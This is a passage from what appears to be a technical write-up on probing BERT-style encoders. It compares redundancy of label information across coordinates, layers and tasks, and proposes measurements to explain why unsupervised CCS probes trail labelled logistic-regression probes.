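| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.8 | 94.2 | 78.4 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 90.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 88.7 | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 83.2 | 75.1 | 54.5 |

The scores are accuracies in percent. For the last column, Fukuhata and Kano kept BERT's original weights and trained two new layers on top. On every task except MNLI, two coordinates did about as well as all of them. The best of only 75 random sets of three coordinates still scored 94.3% on sentiment, so success did not depend on finding one exceptional combination.

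This is redundancy over neurons, and because different coordinates are orthogonal directions, it is also redundancy over directions. But it was found in BERT after fine-tuning on the same task. Fine-tuning trained the model to make the label easy to read from this one vector, which may have pushed many coordinates to change together. The frozen encoder's much lower scores mean we can't assume the original BERT has the same redundancy. If fine-tuning does create many copies of a label, the first example suggests that an unsupervised probe should find the label more easily, but Fukuhata and Kano didn't test one.

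They also fed coordinates from earlier layers into the output layer. Sentiment accuracy dropped sharply below layer 10, while MNLI accuracy had already dropped at layer 11. Because the output layer was trained on layer 12, a drop could mean that the earlier layer lacked the information or that it held the information in other coordinates. Training a new probe at each layer would distinguish these cases.

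New probes show that the distribution of information across layers varies by encoder and by property. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, probes for the type of construction stayed above 90% from layer 2 to layer 12 on every token tested, so the same information could be read from many layers and tokens. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found instead that, in encoders already fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors, the last layer was far better than the middle layers for retrieving matching concepts, and combining layers did not improve retrieval.

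Different tasks can also have different truth directions. This isn't redundancy, because the labels differ. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a logistic-regression probe on each of several tasks and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper loosely calls this near-orthogonal; random directions in 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stronger evidence is that a probe worked on another task only when the two tasks' probe directions were aligned. A CCS probe trained on a mixture of such tasks may find no single direction that works for all of them, but a labelled probe would have the same difficulty.

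### Measurements that would separate the explanations

If logistic regression beats CCS on the same pair differences, the gap indicates only that a direction that predicts the labels exists and that CCS found a different one. The cause may be poor training, a competing feature or low variance along the predictive direction, each of which leads to a different prediction.

| Question | Measurement | How to interpret the result |
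|---|---|---|
| Did the training fail? | Start CCS from the labelled probe's direction | If it stays there and ends with a lower loss than the original run, the optimiser missed a better solution |
| Is the right direction hard to notice? | Variance of the pair differences along the labelled direction, compared with the leading principal components | A small share suggests low salience |
| Does the answer need many directions? | Labelled probe restricted to the first $k$ principal components | A slow rise with $k$ means that it draws on many components |
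| Is the answer redundant? | Several orthogonal labelled probes, and their combined answer | Redundancy if each does well; shared mistakes if combining them barely helps |
| Is it spread over neurons? | Labelled probe restricted to a few coordinates | A large loss of accuracy means that it is |
| Is it spread over layers? | One probe on several layers, compared with the best single layer | A clear gain means that the layers complement each other |

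The first test is fair only if both CCS runs use the same penalty and number of steps, because longer weight vectors can lower the loss along many directions. The second test requires a suitable penalty for the labelled probe. Without one, chance correlations can pull the probe towards low-variance directions, and almost any feature would look hard to notice.

Another test follows a suggestion in the CCS co-author's reply to Roger. Without using labels, the researcher divides the pairs into two groups by the CCS probe's answers and takes the difference between the groups' means as a new direction. Suppose that, in the example with four noisy copies, CCS has stopped at the first coordinate. Its answers are 84% correct, which is enough for the other three coordinates to differ between the groups, and the new direction scores 97%. In the small-difference example, a probe that follows the top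 principal component divides the pairs mainly by noise, so the new direction follows the same noise and stays at about 57%. An improvement would therefore suggest that CCS had found one of several redundant copies, though the researcher needs a few labels to measure it.
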